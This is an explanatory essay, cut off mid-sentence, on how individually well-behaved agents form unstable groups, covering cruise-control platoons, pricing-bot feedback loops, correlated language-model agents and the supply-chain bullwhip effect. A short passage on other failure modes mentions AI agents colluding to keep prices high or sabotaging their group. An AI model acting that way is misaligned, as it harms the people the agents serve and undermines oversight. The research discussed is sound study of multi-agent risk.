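# Collective instability from many individually well-behaved AI agents

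## How well-behaved agents can form an unstable group

Collective instability occurs when small disturbances grow into large failures in a group whose members each work as intended. Control engineers have long studied it in lines of automatically driven cars, and economists in supply chains and financial markets. AI researchers now ask whether groups of AI agents are prone to it too.

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) reports a road test in which seven cars of one 2018 model followed a lead car using their factory adaptive cruise control. The system measures the distance to the car ahead and that car's speed, then brakes or accelerates to hold a set gap. When the lead car slowed from 50 to 44 miles per hour, each car behind it braked harder than the one in front. The lead car had slowed by only 6 miles per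 hour, but the seventh slowed by more than 25, falling below 25 miles per hour, where the system switches off and returns control to the driver. Yet behind a lead car at constant speed, the same system settles into following steadily.

How can a group fail when each member works properly on its own? Does the explanation for cruise control also apply to language model agents?

### Gain, stability and good behaviour

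An agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a cruise controller, a purchasing manager or a trading program. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly reads a situation and chooses actions. A disturbance is any departure from the steady state, such as a car braking, a change in demand or a wrong statement. An agent's gain is the size of its response divided by the size of the disturbance that reached it. The disturbance grows if the gain is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. In the road test the gain averaged about 1.23 per car, since multiplying 6 by 1.23 seven times gives roughly 25. Delay is the time between a disturbance reaching an agent and the agent's response taking effect.

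Describing the gain with a single number is a simplification, but it is enough to show how groups fail. In practice, a car may damp rapid changes in speed and amplify slow ones, and no response can grow past a physical limit, such as a car coming to a stop.

An agent is locally stable if it returns to its steady state after a disturbance while the other agents hold still. The cars in the road test were locally stable and still had a gain of 1.23. This is possible because local stability describes how an agent's own error changes over time, while gain describes how much disturbance it passes on. Engineers call a chain string stable if disturbances along it stay bounded however long the chain is, and they have theorems on when a line of cars meets this condition.

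An agent is well-behaved, as the term is used here, if, judged alone, it does what its designers built it to do and what its users told it to do. This is a weaker requirement than "aligned" often is. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" to mean that a system acts on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or body it works for, but notes that other writers use the word to mean that what the system does is good. Under that richer definition, the puzzle could disappear, because any group failure would show that some member had not been good enough. An agent that is well-behaved in the narrow sense can still make things worse for others, as when cruise control keeps its gap to the car ahead and the driver at the back of the line has to brake hard.

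The specification that people actually used, to hold a gap comfortably behind one other car, did not rule out a gain of 1.23. Telling designers to treat such a gain as a defect, and a car that has it as badly behaved, seems like good advice, but it would add a new requirement to the specification.

### Chains

In a chain, each agent responds to the one before it, so the gains multiply. With a gain of 1.1 per agent, a disturbance grows to 6.7 times its original size after 20 agents and 117 times after 50. With a gain of 0.9, it shrinks to 0.12 times its original size after 20. The difference is harder to see in short chains, because a gain of 1.1 makes the disturbance only 1.6 times as large after five agents, which a tester could easily attribute to noise.

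Errors can also accumulate along a chain of agents when no agent amplifies them. Old errors fade only if the gain is below 1, meaning that each agent passes on a smaller error than it received. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, they tested whether a reader model could still answer ten factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, even though every rewrite followed its instructions. This could have happened without later rewrites enlarging earlier mistakes, if each rewrite lost a little information and none restored it.

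### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, an agent's output passes through other agents and returns as its input. Suppose an outside influence pushes on the group by one unit every round, and g times the group's previous response comes back as new input. The response builds up as 1 + g + g² + g³ + ... If g is below 1, it levels off at 1/(1 − g), which is twice the original push for g = 0.5 and ten times for g = 0.9. If g is exactly 1, the response grows by one unit every round for as long as the push lasts. If g is above 1, the response grows without limit even if the push lasts only one round.

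The final response rises steeply as g approaches 1. Raising g from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it, even though no agent in the loop has changed its behaviour by more than a few per cent. A group can therefore drift close to instability while every member looks much as it did before.

The stability of a group of agents that react to each other depends on the gain around the whole loop, which is the product of the agents' individual gains. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) recounts a 2011 case in which two booksellers on Amazon let programs set their prices. One program charged 0.9963 times the rival's price, presumably to be the cheapest. The other charged 1.270589 times the rival's price, perhaps because its owner did not have the book and meant to buy the rival's copy if an order came in. If either price had been held fixed, the other would have settled after a single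 update, so both programs were locally stable. But although the first program's gain was below 1, the product of the two gains was about 1.266. The price grew by that factor each day, or roughly tenfold every ten days, and a textbook on flies reached $23,698,655.93.

Each response in that loop reinforced the last, but a response that opposes a disturbance can also destabilise a group if it comes late. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models agents that exchange beliefs while a verifier pushes those beliefs back towards the truth. In the least favourable case, where the agents' exchange does nothing to reduce the error, the next error equals the present error minus the correction strength times the error from a few rounds earlier. If the verifier acts on an error one round old, the group is stable at any correction strength below 1. The limit falls to about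 0.62 when the error is two rounds old, 0.45 when it is three and 0.15 when it is ten.

Suppose the verifier corrects with a strength of 0.8 and a delay of two rounds, and the error has stood at 1 for a while. The verifier keeps correcting the old error after it has gone, so the error swings to −1.56, then to +2.15, and the swings keep growing. With the same strength and a delay of one round, the error dies out. Itkin's evidence that real language models behave this way is weaker than the mathematics. When a fixed rule corrected models' numerical estimates, errors varied more at the longer delay in five of six models, but the analysis was exploratory, and a follow-up with 400 factual questions did not establish even the direction of the effect.

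### Synchronisation

Agents synchronise when they do the same thing at the same time because they share a rule, a model or a signal, even if they don't communicate. Suppose 10,000 agents each place orders that typically fluctuate by one unit around their average. If the fluctuations are independent, most cancel, and the total fluctuates by about 100 units, the square root of 10,000. If the agents act identically, nothing cancels and the total fluctuates by 10,000 units.

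Real groups lie somewhere between. Let r be the correlation between the fluctuations of any two agents. The variance of the total is then N(1 + (N − 1)r) times that of one agent. Asking how many independent agents would give an average just as variable leads to the effective number of independent agents:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

For N = 10,000 agents and a correlation of r = 0.05, the effective number of independent agents is about 20, and the total fluctuates by some 2,240 units, more than twenty times as much as under independence. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), which derives the formula, points out that the effective number can never exceed 1/r. With r = 0.05, the first 100 agents count as about 17 independent ones, and the other 9,900 add about three. A correlation this small is also hard to detect, because it takes about 1,600 paired observations for an estimate of 0.05 to be two standard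 errors above zero.

Language models appear to be far more alike than that. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed from each model's orders the part explained by the gap between price and true value. What remained was correlated across models. Averaging more models never brings the variance of this remainder below 0.010, about half of a single model's 0.021, which puts r near 0.5 and the effective number of agents near two. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) applied the same formula, which they credit to Kish (1965), to copies of a small model that debated test questions. Based on the variety of their answers, thirty copies counted as about 1.2 agents on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on arithmetic problems. Agreement lowers the effective number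 whether the shared answer is right or wrong, so a low number doesn't prove harm.

The effective number describes totals and averages, but a group that decides by majority can behave differently. *The Phases of Hierarchy* gives the example of agents who all copy one common vote with probability r and otherwise vote independently. Their effective number levels off at 1/r as N grows, but the majority's sensitivity to a small shift in everyone's leanings keeps growing with the square root of N.

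San Francisco had a case of synchronisation in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and occasionally ask for confirmation before they proceed. These requests are normally scattered, but that Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Each car was acting cautiously, but their requests came close enough together to create a backlog, which in some cases delayed cars and added to the congestion. Waymo does not say how many requests there were, so the size of the effect is unknown. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that pictures from that day show some robotaxis blocking others. He suggests that a system that treats each vehicle as independent has difficulty clearing such a jam. Synchronisation does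 not by itself make a disturbance grow over time, but it makes the first disturbance large, and a loop or a chain can then make it grow.

The three routes differ in what a test of one agent could reveal. Gain along a chain is a property of the single agent, and Gunter and colleagues used runs with just two cars to show that all seven car models they tested were unstable. Assessing a loop requires the gains of every agent in it. Correlation is a property of pairs, so no test of one agent can measure it.

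### Failures of other kinds

Some group failures result from misbehaviour. In collusion, agents cooperate where they ought to compete, for instance by keeping prices high, and the group may remain stable while they do it. In sabotage a member works against the group, and in an attack an outsider does. Hammond and colleagues class collusion as a separate failure mode and attacks as a security problem, and they distinguish both from what they call destabilising dynamics. Chiodo and Müller likewise distinguish their "collisions" from collusion. These categories can overlap in practice, since an attacker can cause the first disturbance and well-behaved agents can then enlarge it. Explaining that growth still requires the kind of account given above.

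Miscoordination more closely resembles collective instability. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars yield to an ambulance by moving right, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, against 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each agent was correct by its own convention. But the failure was complete at the first encounter and did not grow, and a common convention would remove it.

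### The question in AI research

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, give the fullest account so far. They treat a group of agents as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change over time according to fixed equations. If the agents do not learn, the quantities are their actions and the state of their surroundings. If they do learn, their strategies change too, which creates more ways for things to go wrong. For example, a single agent using Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, provably reaches the best strategy under modest conditions. When several agents use it, their strategies can keep cycling in response to one another and never settle.

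Besides such cycles and feedback loops, their list of destabilising dynamics includes chaos, where tiny initial differences lead to wholly different outcomes, and phase transitions, where a small change in conditions abruptly alters how the whole group behaves. Their main historical example is the Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading programs took part in a sudden collapse of American share prices. In a footnote to this example, they raise synchronisation and warn that the problem could become much worse if a few leading models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents.

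Researchers in several fields have since studied this question. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey from control engineering, treats a language model's error as an external disturbance and examines whether the rest of the system stays within bounds. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) examines whether a bank's agents can together exceed the bank's risk tolerance even when each looks acceptable alone. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a threshold beyond which correcting individual agents no longer restores the group. Studies of conformity, including *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) and *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), report groups of models settling on positions that their members did not favour when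 asked alone.

Experiments have begun to measure this instability. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, placed agents from seven leading models in a simulated bank run, where every withdrawal weakens the bank and gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw. No agent was instructed to cause trouble, and 77% of the baseline episodes ended in failure. Most of the evidence on AI agents, like this result, comes from simulations. As of early 2025, researchers had studied destabilising dynamics mainly in small abstract games with simple learning programs, and Hammond and colleagues (2025) knew of no chaotic dynamics in the leading AI systems of the day.

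## Lines of cars under automatic control

Engineers began designing automatic control for lines of vehicles in the 1960s. Levine and Athans (1966) treated a string of fast vehicles as one optimisation problem, and their controller used measurements from every vehicle. Most cars can measure only their own speed, the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is changing. Peppard (1974) studied controllers that work from the distances between neighbouring vehicles, and asked whether disturbances die out along the string.

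*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reports that by the mid-1990s engineers had ruled out the most obvious design, in which each car keeps a constant distance from the one ahead. Most adaptive cruise control (ACC) instead keeps a constant time headway, the gap measured in seconds of travel, so the distance grows with speed.

A car counts as well-behaved here if it is locally stable and holds the gap its driver has chosen, regardless of how it affects the cars behind it.

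### What string stability requires

The standard definition comes from Swaroop and Hedrick (1996). Besselink and Johansson (2017), in *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons*, restate it in terms of how far each car is from its steady position and speed. A line is string stable if:

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every number of cars N, starting deviations that are all below δ lead to deviations that stay below ε at all times.

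Here ε is the furthest any car may stray, and δ is the largest starting disturbance that keeps every car within that limit. This condition is hard to meet because the same δ must work for every N. Suppose each car has a gain of 1.1 and the last car may stray by at most one metre. The first disturbance must then stay below 15 centimetres in a line of 20 cars, and below 9 millimetres in a line of 50. This bound shrinks towards zero as the line gets longer, so no single δ works and the line is string unstable, even though a line of any given length eventually settles down.

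Swaroop and Hedrick's definition covers a line that starts slightly out of place and then runs undisturbed. Real cars constantly meet wind and slopes, so Besselink and Johansson add a continuing disturbance on every car and still require a bound that does not depend on N. They also prove that testing one car can be enough, because the whole line is string stable if each car's largest deviation is at most a fixed fraction, below 1, of the largest deviation of the car ahead, plus an allowance for its own disturbances. With a fraction of 0.9 and an allowance of one centimetre per car, no car's deviation settles above ten centimetres, however many cars join.

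### Cars that keep a constant distance

Suppose each car tries to stay a fixed distance behind the car ahead. Let e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on be the gap errors along the line, where each error is the actual gap minus the desired one. *String stability of energy-saving aircraft formations* (Riehl, Hufstedler and colleagues, 2021) gives a short derivation of the ratio between neighbouring errors.

The derivation uses a standard shorthand in which multiplying by s means taking the rate of change and dividing by s means accumulating over time. The controller C turns a gap error into a command, and the vehicle P turns that command into a position. If p_i is the position of car i, measured from where it should be relative to the others, then:

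p_i = PC e_i

The gap error is the difference between two neighbouring positions, e_i = p_(i−1) − p_i. Since the car ahead follows the same rule, this becomes e_i = PC e_(i−1) − PC e_i. Solving for e_i gives:

e_i = T e_(i−1), where T = PC / (1 + PC)

T is therefore the gain from one car to the next, and it depends on how quickly the disturbance varies. Any disturbance is a mixture of regular waves of different frequencies. For a wave of frequency ω, whose period is 2π/ω seconds, each car multiplies the amplitude of the error by |T(jω)|, the magnitude of T at s = jω, where j is the square root of −1. String stability requires |T(jω)| to be at most 1 at every frequency.

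A car's command sets its acceleration, and position is acceleration integrated twice, so P = 1/s². The simplest sensible controller responds to the gap error with strength k1 and to its rate of change with strength k2. For that controller, |T| is above 1 whenever ω² is below 2k1, so some waves grow for any positive k1 and k2. With both equal to 0.2, every wave with a period longer than about 10 seconds grows, and the worst, with a period near 15 seconds, grows by a factor of 2.5 at each car.

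More elaborate linear controllers run into the same problem. For a vehicle that accumulates its command twice, any stable controller of this kind must satisfy:

∫ ln|T(jω)| / ω² dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity

The logarithm is negative where the car damps a wave and positive where it amplifies one. A real car cannot follow very rapid waves, so it damps them, which makes part of the integral negative. For the whole integral to be zero, the logarithm must be positive at other frequencies, where |T| is above 1. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing down in one place raises the surface in another. The division by ω² gives slow waves more weight, so slight amplification of slow waves can balance a lot of damping of fast ones. A designer can lower the peak by spreading the amplification over more frequencies, but cannot eliminate the amplification. A controller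 that at first reacts in the wrong direction makes the right-hand side positive, which requires more amplification.

Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004) used this constraint to show that no linear controller can make a line of identical vehicles string stable if each vehicle measures only its distance to the one ahead. Measuring relative speed as well does not help, because relative speed is the rate of change of that distance, which k2 already uses.

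The result depends on the physics of the vehicle. Riehl and colleagues note that standard models of aircraft accumulate the command at most once, and in their simulations a formation with fixed spacing can be string stable under an ordinary controller. But wind then leaves each aircraft slightly out of position, where it saves less fuel. The usual fix is to add a term that accumulates the error until it disappears, but this extra accumulation can easily make the formation string unstable.

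### Cars that keep a time headway

ACC avoids the constraint by letting the desired gap depend on the car's own speed. A common model is:

acceleration = k1(gap − g0 − h v) + k2(speed of the car ahead − v)

Here v is the car's speed, g0 is the gap it would leave when stationary and h is the time headway. If the car ahead holds a constant speed, this equation has the same form as the equation for a weight on a spring with friction, where k1 is the stiffness and k2 + k1h is the friction coefficient. The weight comes to rest whenever both are positive, so the car is locally stable for all positive k1, k2 and h.

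The gain from one car's speed to the next is:

T = (k2 s + k1) / (s² + (k2 + k1h)s + k1)

Comparing the sizes of the top and bottom at frequency ω shows that a wave grows exactly when ω² is below k1(2 − k1h² − 2k2h). If the bracket is zero or negative, no wave grows. Without delay, the line is therefore string stable only if:

k1h² + 2k2h ≥ 2

This condition applies to one car's settings, but watching that car settle behind a steady leader would not show whether it is met. With the headway model, the integral equals −πh/2 instead of zero, so damping at some frequencies no longer has to be fully offset by amplification at others. A longer headway allows more damping without amplification. Besselink and Johansson describe the same effect as filtering. A car that keeps a perfect headway follows a smoothed version of the path of the car ahead, while one that keeps a perfect distance copies every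 change of speed.

With k1 = k2 = 0.2 and a headway of 1.5 seconds, the left-hand side is only 1.05. Waves with a period near 21 seconds grow fastest, by about 12% per car. The table shows how this changes with the headway, with k1 and k2 fixed. The last column gives the number of cars that can pass per lane per hour at 30 metres per second, if each car and its stationary gap together take up 10 metres.

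| Headway | k1h² + 2k2h | Peak gain per car | Growth after 7 cars | Growth after 20 cars | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0.60 | 1.33 | 7.2 | 283 | 2,700 |
| 1.5 s | 1.05 | 1.12 | 2.2 | 10 | 1,960 |
| 2.0 s | 1.60 | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1,540 |
| 2.32 s | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1,360 |

Increasing the time gap from 1.5 seconds to a string-stable 2.3 seconds reduces the lane's capacity by about 30%. The longer gap is also just above the range of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds that Korbmacher and colleagues attribute to the international standard for ACC.

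A designer could instead keep the headway at 1.5 seconds and make the car respond more strongly to speed differences. Raising k2 from 0.2 to about 0.52 would be enough if there were no delay. But the car would then brake and accelerate harder whenever the car ahead changed speed, and its passengers would feel it. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that manufacturers have put comfort and smooth driving first, which makes their systems slow to respond.

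In a simpler model with k2 = 0, a car only adjusts its speed to suit its gap. String stability then requires a headway at least twice the time the car takes to adjust its speed. For a single car to return to its steady state without overshooting, the headway must be at least four times that adjustment time. Preventing overshoot in a single car therefore also ensures string stability, but this is not guaranteed once the car also responds to speed differences.

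### Why nonlinear control and local messages do not help

The constraint on constant-distance control applies to linear controllers that use only information about the car ahead. In *Towards a comprehensive impossibility result for string stability*, Farnam and Sarlette (2018) prove that a much larger class of controllers also fails. These controllers can be arbitrarily nonlinear and can change their rules over time. They can also use information about several cars ahead and behind, past data, the length of the line and perfect messages exchanged with neighbouring cars.

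The proof needs three restrictions. All cars except a few at the ends must follow the same or nearly the same rule. They must measure only relative quantities, such as the distance and speed difference between neighbours. The time between controller updates must not shrink as the line gets longer. As before, each car's position is its command summed twice over time, with no friction.

Farnam and Sarlette then construct a disturbance that no such controller can counter in time. It acts like a tailwind that pushes each car slightly harder than the one in front. The push gives the first car no acceleration and the last an acceleration α, with a difference of α/N between any two neighbours. All the cars start at rest with the right spacing.

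After the first moment, every gap has changed by the same tiny amount, so each car in the middle of the line measures the same things as its neighbours. These cars all follow the same rule, so they issue the same command and move together. Moving together does not change the gaps. The wind keeps changing every gap equally, so this happens again at the next update.

This is why nonlinearity is no help. The proof never asks what the rule is, because identical inputs give identical outputs under any rule. Messages fail for the same reason, since a car's neighbours have nothing to report that it does not already know. Only the cars at the two ends are in a different situation, and news of that travels a fixed number of cars per update. Until it arrives, the error in each middle gap after time t is:

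e(t) = α t(t + Δt) / (2N)

where Δt is the time between updates. A longer line makes the difference between neighbours smaller, but it also leaves the middle uninformed for longer. The time t enters twice and the length N only once, so the error that builds up before the news arrives grows in proportion to N.

Suppose cars react only to the car ahead, update ten times a second and are subject to disturbances of at most 1 metre per second squared. When information about the disturbance has reached half the line, the gap errors in the other half are about 13 centimetres in a line of 100 cars, 1.25 metres in a line of 1,000 and 12.5 metres in a line of 10,000. This growth is far slower than the exponential growth in the previous examples, and a motorway platoon of 100 could tolerate errors of 13 centimetres. But these figures are minimums for every controller. When Farnam and Sarlette simulated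 one simple controller, the errors kept growing long after that point before levelling off.

Faster updates reduce the minimum in proportion to Δt². A line with 100 times as many cars would need updates ten times as often to hold it constant, and even that might not make the line string stable. At some point the limits of sensors, engines and communication would matter more. Farnam and Sarlette do not rule out lines in which cars are deliberately given different rules, but they say they have no idea how to design such a line without letting some settings grow without limit.

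Farnam and Sarlette themselves raise the strongest objection to the theorem. String stability must hold under the worst possible disturbance, and a wind that rises so evenly along the line becomes ever less likely as more cars join. If disturbances hit only the first few cars, some controllers that look both ahead and behind do achieve string stability. The theorem shows that designers cannot use relative measurements alone to guarantee that a long line won't fail, but it doesn't show that such a line will fail on an ordinary day.

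### Reference points outside the line

The cars in the proof cannot tell that they are moving differently from one another. A speedometer would let them, because it measures speed against the road. Under the uneven wind, cars further back pick up more speed, so cars that also respond to their own speed no longer have identical inputs. A time headway makes each car respond to its own speed through the term h v, so the theorem does not apply. Strong enough air resistance or friction has a similar effect but uses more fuel.

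Other designs use different outside references. Fróes Silva, Donaire and colleagues (2020), in *String stable integral control design for vehicle platoons with disturbances*, keep the constant distance but let every car also compare its state with a shared reference, such as an imaginary lead vehicle. In simulation, their controller achieves string stability and cancels steady disturbances such as a slope. This requires every car to know the reference. Besselink and Johansson use position on the road as the reference, and have each vehicle repeat the path of the one ahead after a fixed delay, so all vehicles pass any given point at the same speed. This suits heavy lorries on hills, where a constant distance or headway could require a lorry to speed up halfway through a climb, which its engine may not manage.

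Cars can also send each other their speeds and planned manoeuvres by radio, and road tests of this cooperative cruise control have been encouraging. In a 2014 study that Korbmacher and colleagues review, Milanés and Shladover drove the same four cars in both modes, and the line was string unstable with ordinary ACC but string stable with communication. In an earlier test, communication cut the headway to 0.6 seconds, from the usual range of 1.1–2.2 seconds. More recently, *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) describes a controller in which each vehicle follows the two ahead of it, and reports a trial with four vehicles starting from rest. A gain slightly above 1 would be hard to see in a line of only four vehicles.

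These successes are compatible with the theorem because, as Farnam and Sarlette note, the published controllers that achieve string stability with local communication all respond to absolute speed as well. Local communication allows good performance at shorter gaps, but even perfect local messages do not achieve string stability on their own. Korbmacher and colleagues doubt that such communication will spread soon, because it would require substantial changes to infrastructure and regulation.

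### Production cars on the road

Gunter and colleagues ran the platoon test, in which a slowdown of 6 miles per hour grew to more than 25 over seven followers, as the final step of a larger study. They first tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers, one at a time, behind a lead car that changed between set speeds. From recordings of these tests, they estimated each model's k1, k2, headway and sensor delay at its shortest and longest gap settings. All seven models were string unstable at both settings.

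String stability requires k1h² + 2k2h to be at least 2 even without delay, but the estimates give values between about 0.3 and 0.9 for the fourteen combinations of model and setting. Delay raises the gain further. For the model used in the platoon, at the shortest setting, the estimates give a peak gain of about 1.13 without delay and 1.28 with the estimated delay of 0.95 seconds. The average gain on the road was 1.23.

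The problem's severity varied widely between car models. In simulations with the same initial slowdown of 6 miles per hour, the least stable model at its shortest gap setting could not keep its cruise control engaged in platoons of more than four cars, while another model could in platoons of up to 15. For nearly all models, the disturbance grew more slowly at the longest gap setting.

Gunter and colleagues drove only one car model as a platoon, and judged the other six from a linear model fitted to pairs of cars. For the one car model they could check, the linear model underestimated the instability, predicting that the 6 mile-per-hour change in speed would grow to 21 miles per hour when it actually grew to more than 25.

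Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, had already found string instability in a 2015 luxury electric car. They add that a string-unstable platoon of moderate size can still damp some disturbances, because the gain is above 1 only for some waves. In all these results, then, whether a disturbance from braking grows depends on how long and how sharply the car brakes.

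Other groups have confirmed the main finding. According to Korbmacher and colleagues' review, researchers in Sweden tested five cars from four manufacturers and found signs of string instability, with response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. A 2021 test of ten cars in Hungary gave the same result. A team drove seven cars in a line for almost 500 kilometres on public roads and found that platoons of more than three or four cars became too unstable, with a risk of collision.

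The studies differ on whether a driver can solve the problem by choosing a longer gap. An analysis of a database of European tests found that long gap settings promoted string stability, whereas Gunter and colleagues found no long setting that achieved it. One reason may be how manufacturers set up their systems. In all seven of Gunter and colleagues' models, the estimated response to speed differences, k2, was weaker at the longest setting than at the shortest, which offsets part of the benefit of the longer gap.

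These field results contradict earlier simulations, some of which predicted that traffic jams would almost disappear if one car in five had ACC. Modelers could make the simulated systems string stable by choosing suitable settings, and many of the models left out the delays of real sensors and engines. The newest tests of production cars in the 2025 review date from 2021, so the review provides little evidence about cars introduced since then.

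### Human drivers and how one car can calm them

Human drivers amplify disturbances too. In an experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues (2008), 22 people drove around a circular track with no junctions or obstacles, and a stop-and-go wave formed by itself. It is less clear whether ACC is better or worse than human drivers. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that it is often worse, because it responds slowly and, unlike a person, cannot anticipate. Gunter and colleagues did not test human drivers and warned that the ACC cars they tested might still perform better than people.

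A different kind of controller can remove the waves that human drivers create. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), Stern, Cui and colleagues repeated the circular experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre track and controlled one of them. They told the other drivers to follow as in rush-hour traffic and to close any gap that opened. Waves appeared in all three experiments, and the researchers let them continue for at least 45 seconds before switching the control on.

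In the first experiment, the controlled car held a fixed target speed and slowed only when the gap became unsafe. An observer outside the track chose the target. At 7.5 metres per second, almost exactly the average speed of traffic, the variation in speed among all the cars fell by 81% and fuel consumption by 43%. Hard braking nearly stopped, and 14% more cars passed per hour. At 8 metres per second, the target was faster than the traffic, so the car kept catching up and started a wave again. The wave also returned when a human driver resumed normal driving.

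In the second experiment, a trained driver without automation tried to hold a target speed given by the observer, which halved the variation in speed. In the third, the car used its own average speed over the past 38 seconds, about one lap, as the target, with no outside help. The variation fell by 55%, but slightly fewer cars passed per hour than before.

Driving at a steady speed instead of copying the car ahead helped in all three cases. The improvement depended heavily on the target speed. It was largest when that speed was chosen from outside the line, and an error of half a metre per second undid much of it. The percentages compare the wave with the best stretch of control in a single run of each kind, so they are probably close to the most the method can achieve.

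The circular track also helps, because a wave returns to the controlled car on every lap and loses strength each time. On an open road, a wave passes the controlled car only once, and the drivers behind it can start another. Drivers can also change lanes into the gap the controlled car leaves, which nobody could do on the track.

In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, led by several American universities, tested the idea on a real motorway. The researchers put 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues on Interstate 24 near Nashville for five days, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the cars joined the morning rush hour and ran several different controllers, on a stretch where almost 300 cameras tracked the surrounding traffic.

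*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) puts the expected share of controlled cars at 1 to 3% of traffic, or one for every 30 to 100 human drivers. The paper describes a controller that ran on just one of the 100 controlled cars. That car reduced the swings in speed over time and the differences in speed between vehicles around it. Korbmacher and colleagues report that another controller, trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), also improved the flow and reduced stop-and-go waves.

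The motorway results are more realistic than those from the track, but harder to interpret. On the track, the researchers could switch the control off and watch the wave come back. Nobody can repeat the same rush hour without the 100 cars, because demand, accidents and weather change from day to day. The motorway test shows that a few cars can smooth the traffic near them, but how much they improve traffic on the whole road is less certain.

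### Learned controllers with a guarantee

Engineers can check the headway model for string stability by putting three numbers into a formula, but there is no such formula for a neural network controller like the one in Nashville. Developers often just reward string stability during training, which makes it more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, train a second set of networks alongside the controllers to provide a proof. Each agent gets a function V that measures how far it is from its steady state. The proof requires that, at every step:

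an agent's next V ≤ a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' present V, plus a multiple of the disturbance

The weights for each agent must add up to at most 1 − ε, where ε is a fixed positive number. If the largest V in the group is M at one step, the largest V at the next step is at most (1 − ε)M plus the effect of the disturbance. Old errors therefore fade, and continuing disturbances can add up to at most 1/ε times their effect in a single step. This limit is ten times the single-step effect when ε = 0.1, regardless of the size of the group.

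A separate program then checks the inequality under every condition the agents are meant to operate in, including cases absent from training. Any case that violates it goes back into training, and the process repeats. Because each check involves only one agent and its neighbours, adding agents does not produce one huge calculation, and agents in equivalent positions can reuse the same proof.

The guarantee depends on its assumptions. The check uses a learned model of how the agents move, so Zhou and colleagues add a safety margin for the difference between the model and reality. To calculate the margin, they need to know in advance how abruptly the real system can respond, which is hard to establish for a human driver or a car whose software is secret. The proof also covers only a bounded range of conditions, and the guarantee no longer applies if a disturbance pushes an agent outside that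 range. So far the evidence comes from simulations of mixed human and automated platoons, drone formations and small power grids, in which the controllers met the condition with little loss of performance.

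## Supply chains run by people

In a supply chain, changes in orders pass from each firm to its supplier, much as braking passes from one car to the car behind, and they often grow along the way. Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, described this growth in 1958 and analysed it at length in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961). He traced it to firms' ordering policies and to delays in orders and shipments, which can turn a small change in what customers buy into large swings at the factory.

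According to *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that shoppers bought Pampers at a fairly constant rate, while shops' orders to distributors fluctuated and distributors' orders to the company fluctuated even more. The executives named this pattern the bullwhip effect.

The bullwhip ratio is the variance of a firm's orders divided by the variance of demand, which can be either the orders from its own customer or the final demand from shoppers. Variance is the square of the typical swing, so a ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a gain of about 1.22.

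A manager is well-behaved here if she orders sensibly, given what she can see, to keep costs down. Researchers disagree about how far people in supply chains do this, and therefore about whether their mistakes cause the bullwhip effect.

### The Beer Game

Management students have played the Beer Game, developed at MIT, since around 1960. Four people act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player receives beer, fills their customer's orders as far as stock allows, and decides how much to order from the next firm up or, for the factory, how much to brew. An order takes about four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out, and unfilled orders wait in a backlog. Only the retailer sees what shoppers buy. The others see only their own customer's orders, and players may not talk to one another. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week and each case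 on backlog costs $1. The team tries to minimize its total cost.

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed games in which shoppers' purchases rose from four cases a week to eight in the fifth week and stayed there, and nothing else disturbed the chain. The players were students and executives who had each bet a dollar that their team would have the lowest costs. Sterman collected 48 games but kept 11, with 44 players, because the other teams made too many errors in their handwritten records. The most unstable games tended to have the most errors, so the remaining sample slightly overstates how well people play.

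When shoppers' purchases rose by four cases a week, the factory's orders rose by 28, to an average peak of 32. The variance of the factory's orders was 5.5 times that of the retailer's. Backlogs reached 35 cases on average, and then the late beer arrived and the players had too much stock. The average team spent ten times as much as it would have if it had followed a simple ordering rule using the same information.

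The rule was:

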